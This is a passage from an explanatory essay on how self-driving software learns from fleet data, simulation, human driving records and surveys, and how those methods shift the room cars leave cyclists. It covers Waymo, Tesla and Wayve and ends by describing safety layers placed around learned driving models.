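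If the candidate model would have left a cyclist 1.5 metres of space where the active software left 80 centimetres, the car can log the disagreement, but someone still has to judge which model was right. The comparison becomes less informative with every second because the cyclist reacts to the path the car actually took, not the one the candidate proposed.

The developer then sorts the recordings. Waymo extracts the relevant data and categorises it with automatic labelling software. Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, groups its recordings by similarity to find the unusual ones, and looks for situations in which its model performs poorly. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that these cases guide the training. A label can be factual ("cyclist, 80 centimetres") or contain a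 judgement ("too close").

Learning from a mistake also requires an example of better driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company generates improved behaviour for each flagged event and uses it as training data. For the close pass, the improvement might be a wider pass or a longer wait behind the cyclist. Whoever sets the standard for an improvement in effect decides how later cars should treat cyclists. Waymo trains large models first and uses them to train smaller ones that can run inside a car. It tests the changes in simulation and deploys the new software only after confirming, under its safety framework, that there is no unreasonable risk.

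Tesla releases its driving software in stages. In April 2026, employees tested version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) before a group of early public testers received it, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* reports that cars with an older generation of Tesla's computer did not get version 14.3. Two Teslas on the same street can therefore run different releases, and may leave the same cyclist different amounts of room.

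### Copying human drivers

The simplest way to learn from recorded driving is imitation. Each example pairs a situation with what a human driver did next, and training adjusts the network until its path comes close to the driver's. Tesla uses imitation for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive human and is therefore not an ADS. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page supporting its application for European approval, describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans".

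Someone has to decide which driving is high quality, and that decision can change the passing gap even if nobody specifies a distance. Suppose 60 of 100 recorded drivers left a cyclist 1 metre and the other 40 left 1.8 metres. A network that minimises its average squared error would learn to leave 1.32 metres. If the developer discards half of the close passes as poor driving, the gap grows to about 1.46 metres. Many newer models avoid this averaging by predicting several possible paths with a probability for each, but the share of close passes in the data still affects how likely a close pass is. The two programmers imagined by Basl and Behrends argued over the same kind of choice when they discussed how many accidents to include.

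Imitation works as long as the car stays in situations like the recorded ones, but a small error can take it out of them. If the car drifts 20 centimetres towards a cyclist while overtaking, it has to correct the drift. Good drivers rarely drift, so the recordings contain few corrections to learn from, and the car's next choice is more likely to be wrong as well.

The effect grows quickly. Suppose a model chooses an action at each step, takes ten steps a second, and makes an error once in a thousand steps. Over 10 seconds, it would be off course for an average of 0.1 steps if it recovered immediately from each error, and about 4.9 steps if it never recovered from its first. Over 20 seconds, those averages would rise to 0.2 and about 19. As long as errors are rare, the number of steps off course grows in proportion to the length of the drive if the model can recover, and with roughly the square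 of the length if it cannot.

Real cars fall between these extremes, since a small drift often does no harm. Still, collecting more recordings of good driving is an inefficient remedy, because the model needs training on the situations that its own errors lead to.

### Inferring what drivers value

Developers can also try to infer the cost function behind the recorded driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They choose the function's terms, such as distance from the cyclist, delay and harsh braking. The training procedure then searches for weights that give the recorded paths lower values than the alternatives. A planner can apply those weights in places with no recorded driving.

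In the invented example of weighted risk, a wide pass became the better choice once the cyclist's risk counted more than 1.25 times as much as the occupants'. If the recorded drivers pass wide, the procedure can show only that the weight is above 1.25, because weights of 1.3 and 10 explain their behaviour equally well. Recordings from busier and quieter roads would narrow the range.

The drivers may also have passed wide to protect their paintwork. If the developers left paintwork out of the cost function, the procedure would count the extra room as concern for the cyclist. The choice of drivers and the choice of terms therefore both affect which people the software favors. One advantage over plain imitation is that the procedure produces weights that people can read and, if they disagree, overrule.

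### Rewards and penalties in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. This gives it practice in recovering from its own errors, which imitation lacks. Letting it make those errors near real cyclists would be indefensible, so developers do most of this training in simulation. Waymo calls this training the inner learning loop, in which the Critic helps judge the simulated driving. Waymo's outer loop is slower and brings in events from the road.

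Wayve's early experiments were small. The system in its first demonstration learned to drive in a day from camera footage, with occasional corrections by a safety driver, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Kendall recalls that in 2018 Wayve used a network with only 100,000 parameters as an internal simulator for reinforcement learning. The network generated images of the road 30 pixels wide and 3 high, with barely enough detail to show a cyclist.

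The simulated traffic has to react to the car. Waymo considers replaying recordings insufficient, because the recorded vehicles do not respond to what the car does. The Munich simulations of ethical planning had the same weakness. In closed-loop simulation, when the car brakes, the driver behind it brakes too. Waymo (2026) illustrates its newer World Model with a vehicle travelling the wrong way. The simulation begins as a real event and then continues with generated camera and lidar images.

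There is dispute over how closely such a world resembles the real one. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another developer, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on paired tests of how a robotaxi drives in simulation and on the road. A high overall score could still hide errors in rare interactions. For example, if simulated cyclists never wobble when a car passes close, the model will learn that passing close is harmless.

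Learning from rewards makes the preference between people more explicit than imitation does, because someone has to set the rewards. Suppose that the model loses 1 point for each second it waits behind a cyclist, that a close pass saves 20 seconds, and that 3 in a million close passes injure the cyclist. If the penalty for an injury is 5 million points, the expected penalty for passing is 15 points, less than the 20 points for waiting, so the car passes. Raising the injury penalty to 10 million doubles the expected penalty to 30 points, and the car waits. The decision changes at an injury penalty of about 6.7 million points.

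In practice, the model might never encounter the penalty. A training run with 100,000 simulated close passes would have about a 74% chance of containing no injuries, so the model could learn that close passes carry no penalty. To prevent this, developers can simulate dangerous moments more often than they occur, or penalise closeness itself. The second solution again requires someone to set a number for how close is too close.

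Tesla's notes for version 14.3, which Electrek reproduces, show such choices in a real product. Tesla improved the handling of small animals with harder training examples and additional rewards for "proactive safety". A car that brakes harder for a squirrel may be safer for the squirrel and more dangerous for the motorcyclist behind, depending on the size of the reward. The same release reduced "minor tailgating" and unnecessary bias in the car's lane position. Goodall identified following distance and lane position as everyday settings that distribute risk. Tesla credits an upgrade to reinforcement learning with improvements in many different situations. The notes don't give any new following distance, reward values or before-and-after crash rates, so an outsider can see that the balance of risk has changed but not by how much.

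### One network for the whole task

In a conventional system, developers can train the part that detects cyclists separately from the part that plans how to overtake them. An end-to-end model is trained as a whole, so an error in the final path leads to adjustments throughout the network. The early layers learn to extract whatever information improves the driving, including details that no engineer thought to define, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder.

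The drawback is that the finished network contains no separate weight for the cyclist's safety, so an engineer who wants the car to leave more room has to change the examples or the rewards, retrain the model and check what else has changed. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation for the Dutch vehicle authority, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) note that it is sometimes impractical to hold such a system to specific limits, which makes approval harder.

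Waymo regards pure end-to-end designs as black boxes that are hard to explain. Its own model is also trained end to end, but it keeps an explicit description of objects and road layout in the middle, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path. Kendall disagrees with the criticism. He argues that it was reasonable five or ten years ago to say these networks could not be interpreted, but that it no longer is, and that it is naive to expect to trace an outcome to a single line of code in any complex intelligent machine.

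Even if Kendall is right, tools for studying a network after an incident do not give the public a specific passing distance to debate beforehand. For ethical decisions, losing the chance to hold that debate is the more serious problem.

### How Waymo, Tesla and Wayve update their software

The three companies collect data from different kinds of cars, which affects what their models can learn.

| | Source of road data | Training | Route to the road |
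|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Its own driverless taxis | Corrected versions of flagged events, plus reinforcement learning in simulation | Simulation, then a safety review |
| Tesla | Customers' cars, with the owner's consent for fleet-learning clips | Imitation of human driving, plus reinforcement learning on hard cases from the fleet | Numbered releases, with employees first for version 14.3 |
| Wayve | Its own test cars, carmakers and other fleets | One end-to-end model, trained on recorded and simulated driving | Software loaded into the car beforehand |

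Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of people driving, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. It therefore learns increasingly from how other road users respond to its own cars. This is useful because pedestrians may treat a driverless car differently. It could also reinforce the software's habits, because a cyclist who has learned to keep away from Waymo cars will not appear in recordings of close passes.

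Tesla's version 2026.14.6.6 uses one model for its supervised driving, its Robotaxi service and Smart Summon, the feature that brings a parked car to its owner. A change in the training data can therefore affect both supervised cars and taxis. In a supervised car, the driver can correct the new behaviour before it does harm.

Wayve expects access to much more data from customers' cars. Nissan plans to put Wayve's software into mass-produced vehicles and learn from the conditions they encounter, according to Just Auto's *Nissan, Wayve agree to co-develop AI-based ProPilot*. Welsch (2026), in *AI that drives change*, puts the start of production in Nissan's 2027 financial year.

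Tesla publishes version numbers and release notes, while Waymo's accounts of its learning loops don't include a release schedule. How often a company retrains a model is a poor guide to how often the software in its cars changes, because many candidate models are never deployed.

None of the three companies describes a car that retrains its own driving model on the road, though some of the language around their products suggests otherwise. Internet Info Agency wrote that version 14.3 lets individual cars interact with Tesla's global fleet, but in its examples Tesla trains its networks on rare events from other cars. Auto Express described Wayve's approach as "learning on the job", although Wayve took a single model to 90 cities in 2025 without retraining it. Wayve also calls its method federated learning, by which it means combining data from several companies into one model. Researchers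 generally use that term for training on many separate devices.

A car can also reason about a new situation without changing its model. According to IoT Insider, Nvidia's Alpamayo, a platform launched in 2026, is meant to let vehicles work through complex situations and infer likely outcomes. The conclusions may differ from one street to the next even though the software stays the same. By the definitions used here, all of this is fleet learning or ordinary operation. Self-learning in operation remains a proposal for these companies' driving models.

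### Signals, roadside cameras and city traffic systems

A car needs some information that its sensors can't detect. A signal controller has data on when the light will change. A camera on a pole can show a cyclist hidden behind a parked lorry, and a traffic control centre may have a report that a road several streets away is closed. For the car waiting behind a cyclist before a bend, a camera on the far side could show whether anything is coming.

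The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, argues in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that better information exchange between automated vehicles and other road users can help avoid dangerous situations. It recommends machine-readable traffic rules and a common framework for communication between vehicles and infrastructure.

City data can serve as a live input or as training material. As a live input, they change what the car does without changing its software. Waymo already uses its maps this way, updating them continuously for the car to use alongside its sensors. A new bus lane can therefore change the car's behaviour overnight while the driving model stays the same. Someone who wants every change in behaviour to go through a release would have to put map updates through one too.

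Roadside recordings used for training cover people whom the fleet misses, including cyclists passed by every make of car. They can also show how often near misses occur at a junction before and after the city changes its layout. Tesla acknowledges on its Article 39 page that it cannot directly sort its fleet-wide data by traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. City traffic counts could supply the traffic density if someone matched them to the right road and hour.

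Roadside cameras record traffic from a different angle than a car's own cameras, so their images are more suitable for teaching a car how cyclists move than for teaching it to recognise them. Cities also tend to install equipment where traffic is heavy, and a country lane with a blind bend may have none. If cars drive more safely where cameras help them, the residents of well-equipped districts will benefit most.

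Live data can also be late or missing. If a camera's message is half a second old, a lorry travelling at 15 m/s has moved 7.5 metres since. If the camera sends no warning, the lane may be empty or the camera may be broken. A car that took the lack of a warning to mean the lane was empty would put the cyclist and the people coming the other way at risk whenever a camera was broken. The software therefore has to be able to drive without the city's data, which limits how much a developer can save by relying on it.

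### Cases that no author had listed

The best argument for learning from the road is that it reveals situations nobody would have thought to specify. Waymo (2023) gives an example from streets blocked by emergency vehicles. When a car has to turn round there in several moves, first responders find it more reassuring if the first move is in reverse. An engineer writing rules for emergency scenes would hardly have guessed this, so road experience was needed to discover it. Once the company knew, though, an engineer could have added a one-line rule instead of retraining a network.

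Other situations are hard to cover with a short rule. Kendall describes a road worker who was unrolling something like a carpet across a pedestrian crossing and did not want to step out. The car had to judge whether it could pass without giving way. A rule that requires cars to stop for anyone at a crossing would have made the car wait anyway.

Large fleets also encounter rare events often. Tesla's supervised fleet was covering about 29 million miles a day by late April 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). If it had fatal crashes at the rate Goodall gives for human drivers, one every 65 million miles, it would have one about every two days. At the same rate, Waymo would have had only about three in its entire history of 200 million miles, which helps to explain its reliance on simulation.

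These are opportunities to learn, but the data can be missing or inconclusive. Tesla may receive no fleet-learning clip if the owner has not agreed to share data, and a recording of one crash does not show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. The International Transport Forum considers synthetic data useful where real data are scarce, but warns that they can introduce new biases.

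A more ordinary strength of learning from data is that the software can pick up local customs. When a car meets a bus on a narrow road, the drivers work out who goes first from small movements that traffic law barely covers. According to Auto Express, Wayve's software picks this up from human driving. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* that when Wayve moved into the United States, its model approached its British performance after 500 hours of additional American data. A developer using written rules would have had to go through the differences between British and American driving one by one.

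Wayve's 90-city tour offers some evidence about driving on unfamiliar roads. The company had no earlier data from 14% of the cities and only sparse data from carmakers or other fleets for another 47%. The same model drove for more than 10,000 hours across all 90 cities under human supervision. These figures show how widely the model could be used, but they don't measure how much room it left cyclists in places where local drivers leave very little.

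Software that learns driving customs can also learn to break traffic rules. Tesla has asked European authorities to let its supervised software exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 randomly selected European samples in which the software had exceeded the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. This is good evidence that the software can fit in with other drivers, but it doesn't show whether cars should copy those drivers' speed.

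## Whether driving records and surveys can show what a car ought to do

Tesla's comparison with surrounding traffic shows that its software drives much as people do. To conclude that it ought to drive that way, we need a further premise, such as that people generally choose their speeds well. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what is the case never imply, by themselves, what ought to be the case. This is known as the is-ought problem, and it affects every model trained on driving records.

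Surveys come closer than driving records to showing what a car should do, because respondents give their views on that question directly. But a survey answer is still only a fact about what someone said, and a developer needs a reason to let it decide how the car treats a cyclist.

### How much room drivers leave

In 2018 the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel began a project called Radmesser, which fitted 100 bicycles with distance sensors. Google Maps Mania's *Berlin's Bike Plans* (2019) reports that the sensors had recorded more than 16,000 cars overtaking. In 9,402 cases (roughly 59%) the driver left less than the 1.5 to 2 metres that the police recommended, and in 3,019 cases (roughly 19%) less than 1 metre.

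A model that copied the typical driver in these recordings would pass cyclists too closely. If it instead reproduced the full range of human behaviour, it would still do so more than half the time, and would come within a metre of about one cyclist in five.

The law has since become stricter. According to TOUR's *Measuring distance in road traffic* (2023), German law has required at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere since April 2020. Some of the 9,402 passes may have met the urban minimum, since the count used a looser standard. But the 3,019 closest ones would all be offences today, and the recordings don't reflect the change in the law. A developer who kept training on them would teach the car to break a rule that didn't exist when the drivers were recorded.

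The result also depends on where people drive. The European Press Prize describes a 10-kilometre trial ride for the same project, during which 123 vehicles overtook the cyclist. Only 34 of them came closer than 1.5 metres and four closer than 1 metre, so a model that copied the typical driver on that route would have complied. Researchers at the University of Freiburg found that drivers leave cyclists no more room, and sometimes less, on streets with low speed limits or cycle lanes, where cyclists expect to be safer. A model that learned to adapt its driving to the street could therefore pass cyclists closest where a city had redesigned the street to protect them.

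Driving records are still useful for deciding how much room a car should leave when it passes a cyclist. They can show how cyclists react to a close pass, how long a car has to wait for a wide one, and whether a rule can be followed on a narrow street. If many drivers break a rule, it may be badly designed or the drivers may be impatient, and the recorded distances alone do not show which.

### A rolling stop that Tesla programmed

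In January 2022 Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars in the United States because their driver-assistance software could roll through stop signs. This looks like a network picking up a bad human habit, but Tesla had set the behaviour deliberately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the American road safety regulator, describes a function that Tesla introduced with a release in October 2020. It let the car cross a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), provided that seven conditions held:

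- The driver had enabled the function.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Drivers enabled the function by choosing a profile called "Assertive", according to Motor Authority.

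Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car continued without stopping only when the view was clear and nobody was around. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. But these conditions depend on what the software detects. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the software treats the junction as empty and the car rolls through, whereas a full stop would give the cameras another second or two to detect the cyclist. After two meetings with the regulator, Tesla disabled the rolling-stop function in a new release. This was easy because engineers had written it as a separate function with its own conditions.

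Incomplete stops came up again in February 2023, when Tesla recalled 362,758 cars. The regulator listed such stops among its examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions (Fortune, 2023). That August, Musk demonstrated version 12 of the software, in which trained networks replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes the car slowing at a stop sign and driving over the painted line without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system specially to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

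That training seems to have had an effect. In tests on fixed routes in six European cities in 2025, Tesla counted 2,516 passes in 2,707 encounters with stop signs, or 92.9%. A pass meant that the safety driver saw no need to intervene. The software was far from the human habit by then, but stop signs were still among its weakest points, compared with a pass rate of 99.7% at pedestrian crossings.

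### Common mistakes and rare good driving

Mobileye, which competes with Tesla, uses rolling stops and rude driving as examples in arguing against learning from human driving alone. In their 2024 talk *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz point out that training by imitation favours what is "common & incorrect" over what is "rare & correct".

The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that 99.5% of recorded drivers roll through a stop sign, and that the model gives rolling through a probability of q. Training then maximises

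0.995 · log q + 0.005 · log(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 0.995. A hundred times as many recordings would make that estimate more precise without moving it towards stopping. A car that always took the most probable path would never stop at all.

This is correct for plain imitation, but developers can change what the model learns from. They can discard the rolling stops, which in this example leaves five recordings out of every thousand. They can give the full stops more weight, but each would have to count 199 times as much as a rolling stop for full stops to make up half the total, and about 19,700 times as much for them to make up 99%. They can also add rewards. GM's *Compound AI* describes training that rewards progress and safety and penalises collisions and boundary violations. Tesla also pays trained operators, who have driven almost two million miles by hand in Europe to collect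 better examples, which the company calls "Golden Manual" data.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz reply that the hand-written code has only moved "offline", out of the car and into the training process. They are largely right. To discard rolling stops from the training data, someone has to define a full stop, including how long the wheels must be still and how far from the line. An operator who drives "golden" miles needs some idea of how much room to leave a cyclist. A rule for filtering the data is a written standard, so the developer has specified part of the behaviour in advance.

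Developers can avoid writing down a standard for good driving by asking people to pick the better of two clips. The standard then exists only in the raters' heads, where nobody else can examine it. Developers can also discard any driving that led to a crash. That would remove some dangerous habits, but nearly all close passes end without a crash and would stay in the data. Mobileye separates correct from incorrect driving with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whose constants people also have to choose.

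People sometimes disagree about which behaviour is the mistake, as they did over Tesla's request to exceed speed limits in Europe. Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30*, reports on a test by Johanna.be, a Brussels group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. Over about 400 kilometres, Tesla's software was too fast in 55% of the sections with a 30 km/h limit, where it averaged 44 km/h. It also tried to pass cyclists illegally, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026). The speeding may be due as much to a setting as to imitation, because users could choose how far the car exceeded the limit, up to a maximum of 50% in Europe, which allows 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

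The Swedish transport administration objected that systematic speeding could weaken the law and reduce the safety benefits of automation, according to 周's *自动驾驶可以超速？* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reports. The European Transport Safety Council also opposed Tesla's speed offset function in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). Germany's transport ministry, however, accepted speeds up to 10% above the limit because small excesses can smooth the flow of traffic, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved cutting the speed margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026).

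This dispute was about how much lawbreaking smoother traffic can justify, and more traffic measurements would not have settled it. The new margin is a written number that regulators negotiated with the company. It may change again, since EU member states could vote on the software on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### Turning survey answers into a vote

Researchers can also ask people what a car should do. The largest such survey is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups should die. The groups may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. The groups can include up to 20 types of character, such as a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor or a dog. Each session has 13 dilemmas.

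In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used these answers to build a procedure that a car could follow. They argue that since even ethicists can't agree on the right principles, society's aggregated opinion can serve as an approximation of them. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

The system begins by learning a model of every voter. It describes each outcome x by 23 features, such as the number of characters and whether they are passengers, and estimates how much weight the voter gives to each feature. If β stands for the voter's list of weights, the outcome's score is β·x, the sum of all the features multiplied by their weights. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

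P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 84%.

Running 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so the system averages their weights beforehand. When a dilemma arises, the software uses these averages to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it.

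They also prove that the choice of voting rule makes little difference once the average model exists, because any rule that meets some mild conditions accepts the highest-scoring outcome as a winner. But averaging is itself a choice about how to count votes. Suppose two voters prefer outcome A by 0.2 each, and a third prefers outcome B by 1. On average B leads by 0.2, so the car chooses B, although two of the three voters prefer A. Whether strong preferences should outweigh a majority is an old question about voting, and the theorem does not resolve it.

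In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little information, but these figures don't measure how well the individual models represent their voters. In a separate simulation with artificial voters, the learned models found the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, more than twice as many as visitors to the Moral Machine supplied, and 92.4% of the time after 100.

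### Training on the preferences of two raters

A more recent experiment used human preferences to train the driving model itself. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed software that takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision and either holds course, swerves left or swerves right. The team wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. For each scenario, a codebook defined the "utilitarian" answer as the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, holding course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

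Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of simulated manoeuvres and said which was more ethical. A reward model learned to give higher scores to the manoeuvres they preferred. The driving model then trained for two million steps on a reward that was 70% this learned score and 30% fixed safety terms.

The software trained with human feedback agreed with the codebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Software that always swerved left would have agreed in half of the full set. When the team removed the human feedback and trained on a directly specified reward, agreement reached 90.3%. The 90.3% is the peak of a training curve and the 42.5% is a test result, so the difference between them only roughly indicates the effect of the feedback.

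Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the model learned this preference faithfully rather than failing. Their evidence also fits a more ordinary explanation. In the caption to one of their graphs, they blame overfitting, meaning that the reward model had learned noise in the raters' choices. The trained model also never swerved left, though it did swerve right, and a preference for self-sacrifice or for holding course would hardly explain that. The accuracy figure can't show which explanation is right, because it measures agreement with the codebook and not with the raters.

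The study was small, and its stated findings cover only its two raters, not people in general. It does illustrate a practical difficulty with learned preferences. Engineers can look for the fault when software departs from a written rule, but when it departs from the codebook because of human feedback, they first have to work out whether the departure is a fault or reflects somebody's values.

### What survey answers leave out

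Visitors to the Moral Machine know who will die in each case, whereas the car behind the cyclist has only probabilities, and most possible injuries fall between a bruise and death. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain neither probabilities nor degrees of harm, but they attribute at least some of their system's limitations to its being a first version, not to the approach, which seems reasonable here. Researchers could ask people whether the car should lower a cyclist's risk by 2 in a million if this raises its occupants' risk by 2.5 in a million, and the Munich researchers did take the weights for their planner from a survey. But few people have a settled opinion about such numbers, so the answers could depend heavily on how the question is worded.

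Noothigattu and colleagues also concede that some visitors may have been poorly informed or may have answered carelessly, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out across so many voters. They cite a later project that used the same approach to distribute donated food in Pittsburgh. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. For passing distances, a panel of cyclists, drivers and residents who had time to study the risks might be a better source than a million casual visitors.

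Averaging cannot remove systematic differences. The Moral Machine's researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. Respondents in a cluster of mainly East Asian and Islamic countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young, while those in Latin American and French-speaking countries were more inclined to spare women and people of high status. A worldwide average would fit none of the clusters well, and it would give the most weight to countries where the website was popular. Developers could instead average within each country. The room a car leaves a cyclist could then vary by country, as speed limits do, but it is much harder to accept that whose life the car protects would also vary.

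The preference for people of high status shows that majorities may endorse discrimination. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. A defender of voting can leave such features out, and the system already puts legal constraints before the vote. Noothigattu and colleagues hope to add more ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only where those principles do not settle the case. This would meet the objection, but only because principles that did not come from the votes would overrule them. They also cite an argument that aggregated views may be morally better than any individual's because personal mistakes cancel out, but prejudices that most voters share do not cancel out.

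People may not mean what they say in surveys. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which people favoured saving the greater number in the abstract but resisted the idea when it applied to themselves or their families. Both responses are stated opinions, so the study doesn't show how the same people drive. Even if driving did differ from survey answers, a defender of surveys could argue that the answers are the better guide, because people give them calmly, while a swerve in an emergency is mostly reflex.

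That defence is persuasive for crashes but less complete for everyday driving, where people have time to think. A driver who leaves cyclists 90 centimetres when passing may well say in a survey that 1.5 metres is right. The driver could sincerely believe this and fail to act on it, or could be giving the respectable answer while caring more about getting home. The developer has to decide whether the recording or the survey should count, and cannot settle that from either kind of data.

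### Updating facts and updating weights

Developers still have reason to learn from road data, which can show that a probability in Goodall's formula for weighted risk was wrong. But crash records can't show in the same way that a cyclist's injury should have counted for more or less than a passenger's.

The table below uses the invented figures for overtaking a cyclist to make the difference clearer. The cyclist's risk is still 1 injury per million wide passes and 3 per million close ones, and the occupants' risk in a close pass is still 0.5 per million. The old release counts the cyclist's risk double.

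| Release | Weight on the cyclist's risk | Occupants' risk in a wide pass | Total for a wide pass | Total for a close pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | Wide |
| Update with new facts | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | Close |
| Update with a new weight | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | Close |

Both updates make the car pass cyclists more closely, and a cyclist could not tell which one had been installed. One update reflects the developer's finding that oncoming traffic is more dangerous than the old release assumed. The agreed weight for cyclists then leads to a different manoeuvre, and anyone who accepted that weight has a reason to accept the result, even if it is unwelcome. The other update changes the weight itself, which might happen through retraining on ordinary drivers, who often pass close. Cyclists would then count for half as much as before, although nobody had decided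 that they should.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, make a similar distinction between perception, which they treat as factual, and planning, which trades safety against usefulness. They want that trade-off to be transparent so that society can have a say in it through regulation. The distinction is useful but less clear than they suggest, because perception also involves value judgements. For example, the software needs a threshold for how likely a shape is to be a cyclist before the car brakes, and a lower threshold protects cyclists but subjects the people behind to more needless braking.

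Severity ratings also combine facts with value judgments. Medical records can show how often a collision at 30 km/h causes a lasting injury, but not how many broken legs are as bad as one death. A developer who updates a severity table with new crash data should keep the injury rates separate from the values people have assigned to those injuries.

Facts can also be good reasons to change a weight. If recordings and interviews showed that close passes frighten many people into giving up cycling, the public might want the software to count fear as well as injury. A survey might also show that opinion had shifted since the last release. Fixing the weights for ever would therefore be odd. But such a change needs a stated reason that others can dispute, and it should not happen unannounced as a side effect of routine retraining.

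It is difficult to separate estimates of risk from the priority given to cyclists in an end-to-end model, which has no separate weight for a cyclist's safety. Retraining on a month of new recordings can change both. If the next release passes cyclists more closely, even its developers may not know whether it has learned something about oncoming traffic or copied drivers' impatience. To learn facts from the fleet without changing the priorities, developers have to store the priorities somewhere that retraining does not alter.

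## Placing fixed limits around a learned driving model

Developers can store those priorities in a separate layer of software that checks every path a learned model proposes before the car follows it. The layer accepts, alters or replaces the path. The model can select any path within the layer's written limits, which form a safety envelope. For the cyclist, the envelope might be a minimum gap of 1.5 metres. The model would then control when to pass and whether to leave more room.

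### Goodall's three phases

Goodall proposed an arrangement of this kind in 2014, with three phases to be introduced as the technology became available. In the first phase, the car follows written rules and minimises overall harm. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on the rules openly, so that no carmaker can favour its own customers in secret. Goodall suggested starting from widely accepted principles: an injury is better than a death, property damage is better than an injury, and vulnerable road users take priority. If two paths would cause similar injuries, the software falls back on a numerical measure of safety, perhaps derived from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine.

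The second phase adds machine learning. A neural network trains on simulations and on recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions as more or less ethical, with more time to decide than a driver has in an emergency. The rules from the first phase still apply as boundaries, and the network handles situations they do not cover. Goodall wanted the boundaries because a network that trains on too narrow a set of cases could learn morals that nobody intended.

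In the third phase, the software must also explain its decisions in ordinary language, because engineers who don't know why a car behaved badly cannot prevent it from doing so again. Researchers already had techniques for extracting readable rules from a trained network, but Goodall warned that some decisions fit no rule accurately and that some extracted rules are too complex to be useful.

The ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had earlier recommended a similar hybrid because they saw limitations in both top-down methods, which start from principles, and bottom-up methods, in which software learns from examples. Goodall borrowed their comparison of the hybrid to a child's moral education, in which parents enforce limits while the child is still learning to think about right and wrong.

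How much is left to the network in the second phase depends on how precise the rules are. "Protect vulnerable road users first" might apply every time the car overtakes, or only in crashes. If it applies only in crashes, the network would determine how much room the car leaves when passing a cyclist.

### One decision cycle

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) put a written guard around TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving model, without changing the model itself. In each cycle, the model first uses camera, lidar and radar readings to propose a steering command and a speed command, which ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The guard receives these commands along with the model's planned path, its list of detected objects and its map of the surroundings.

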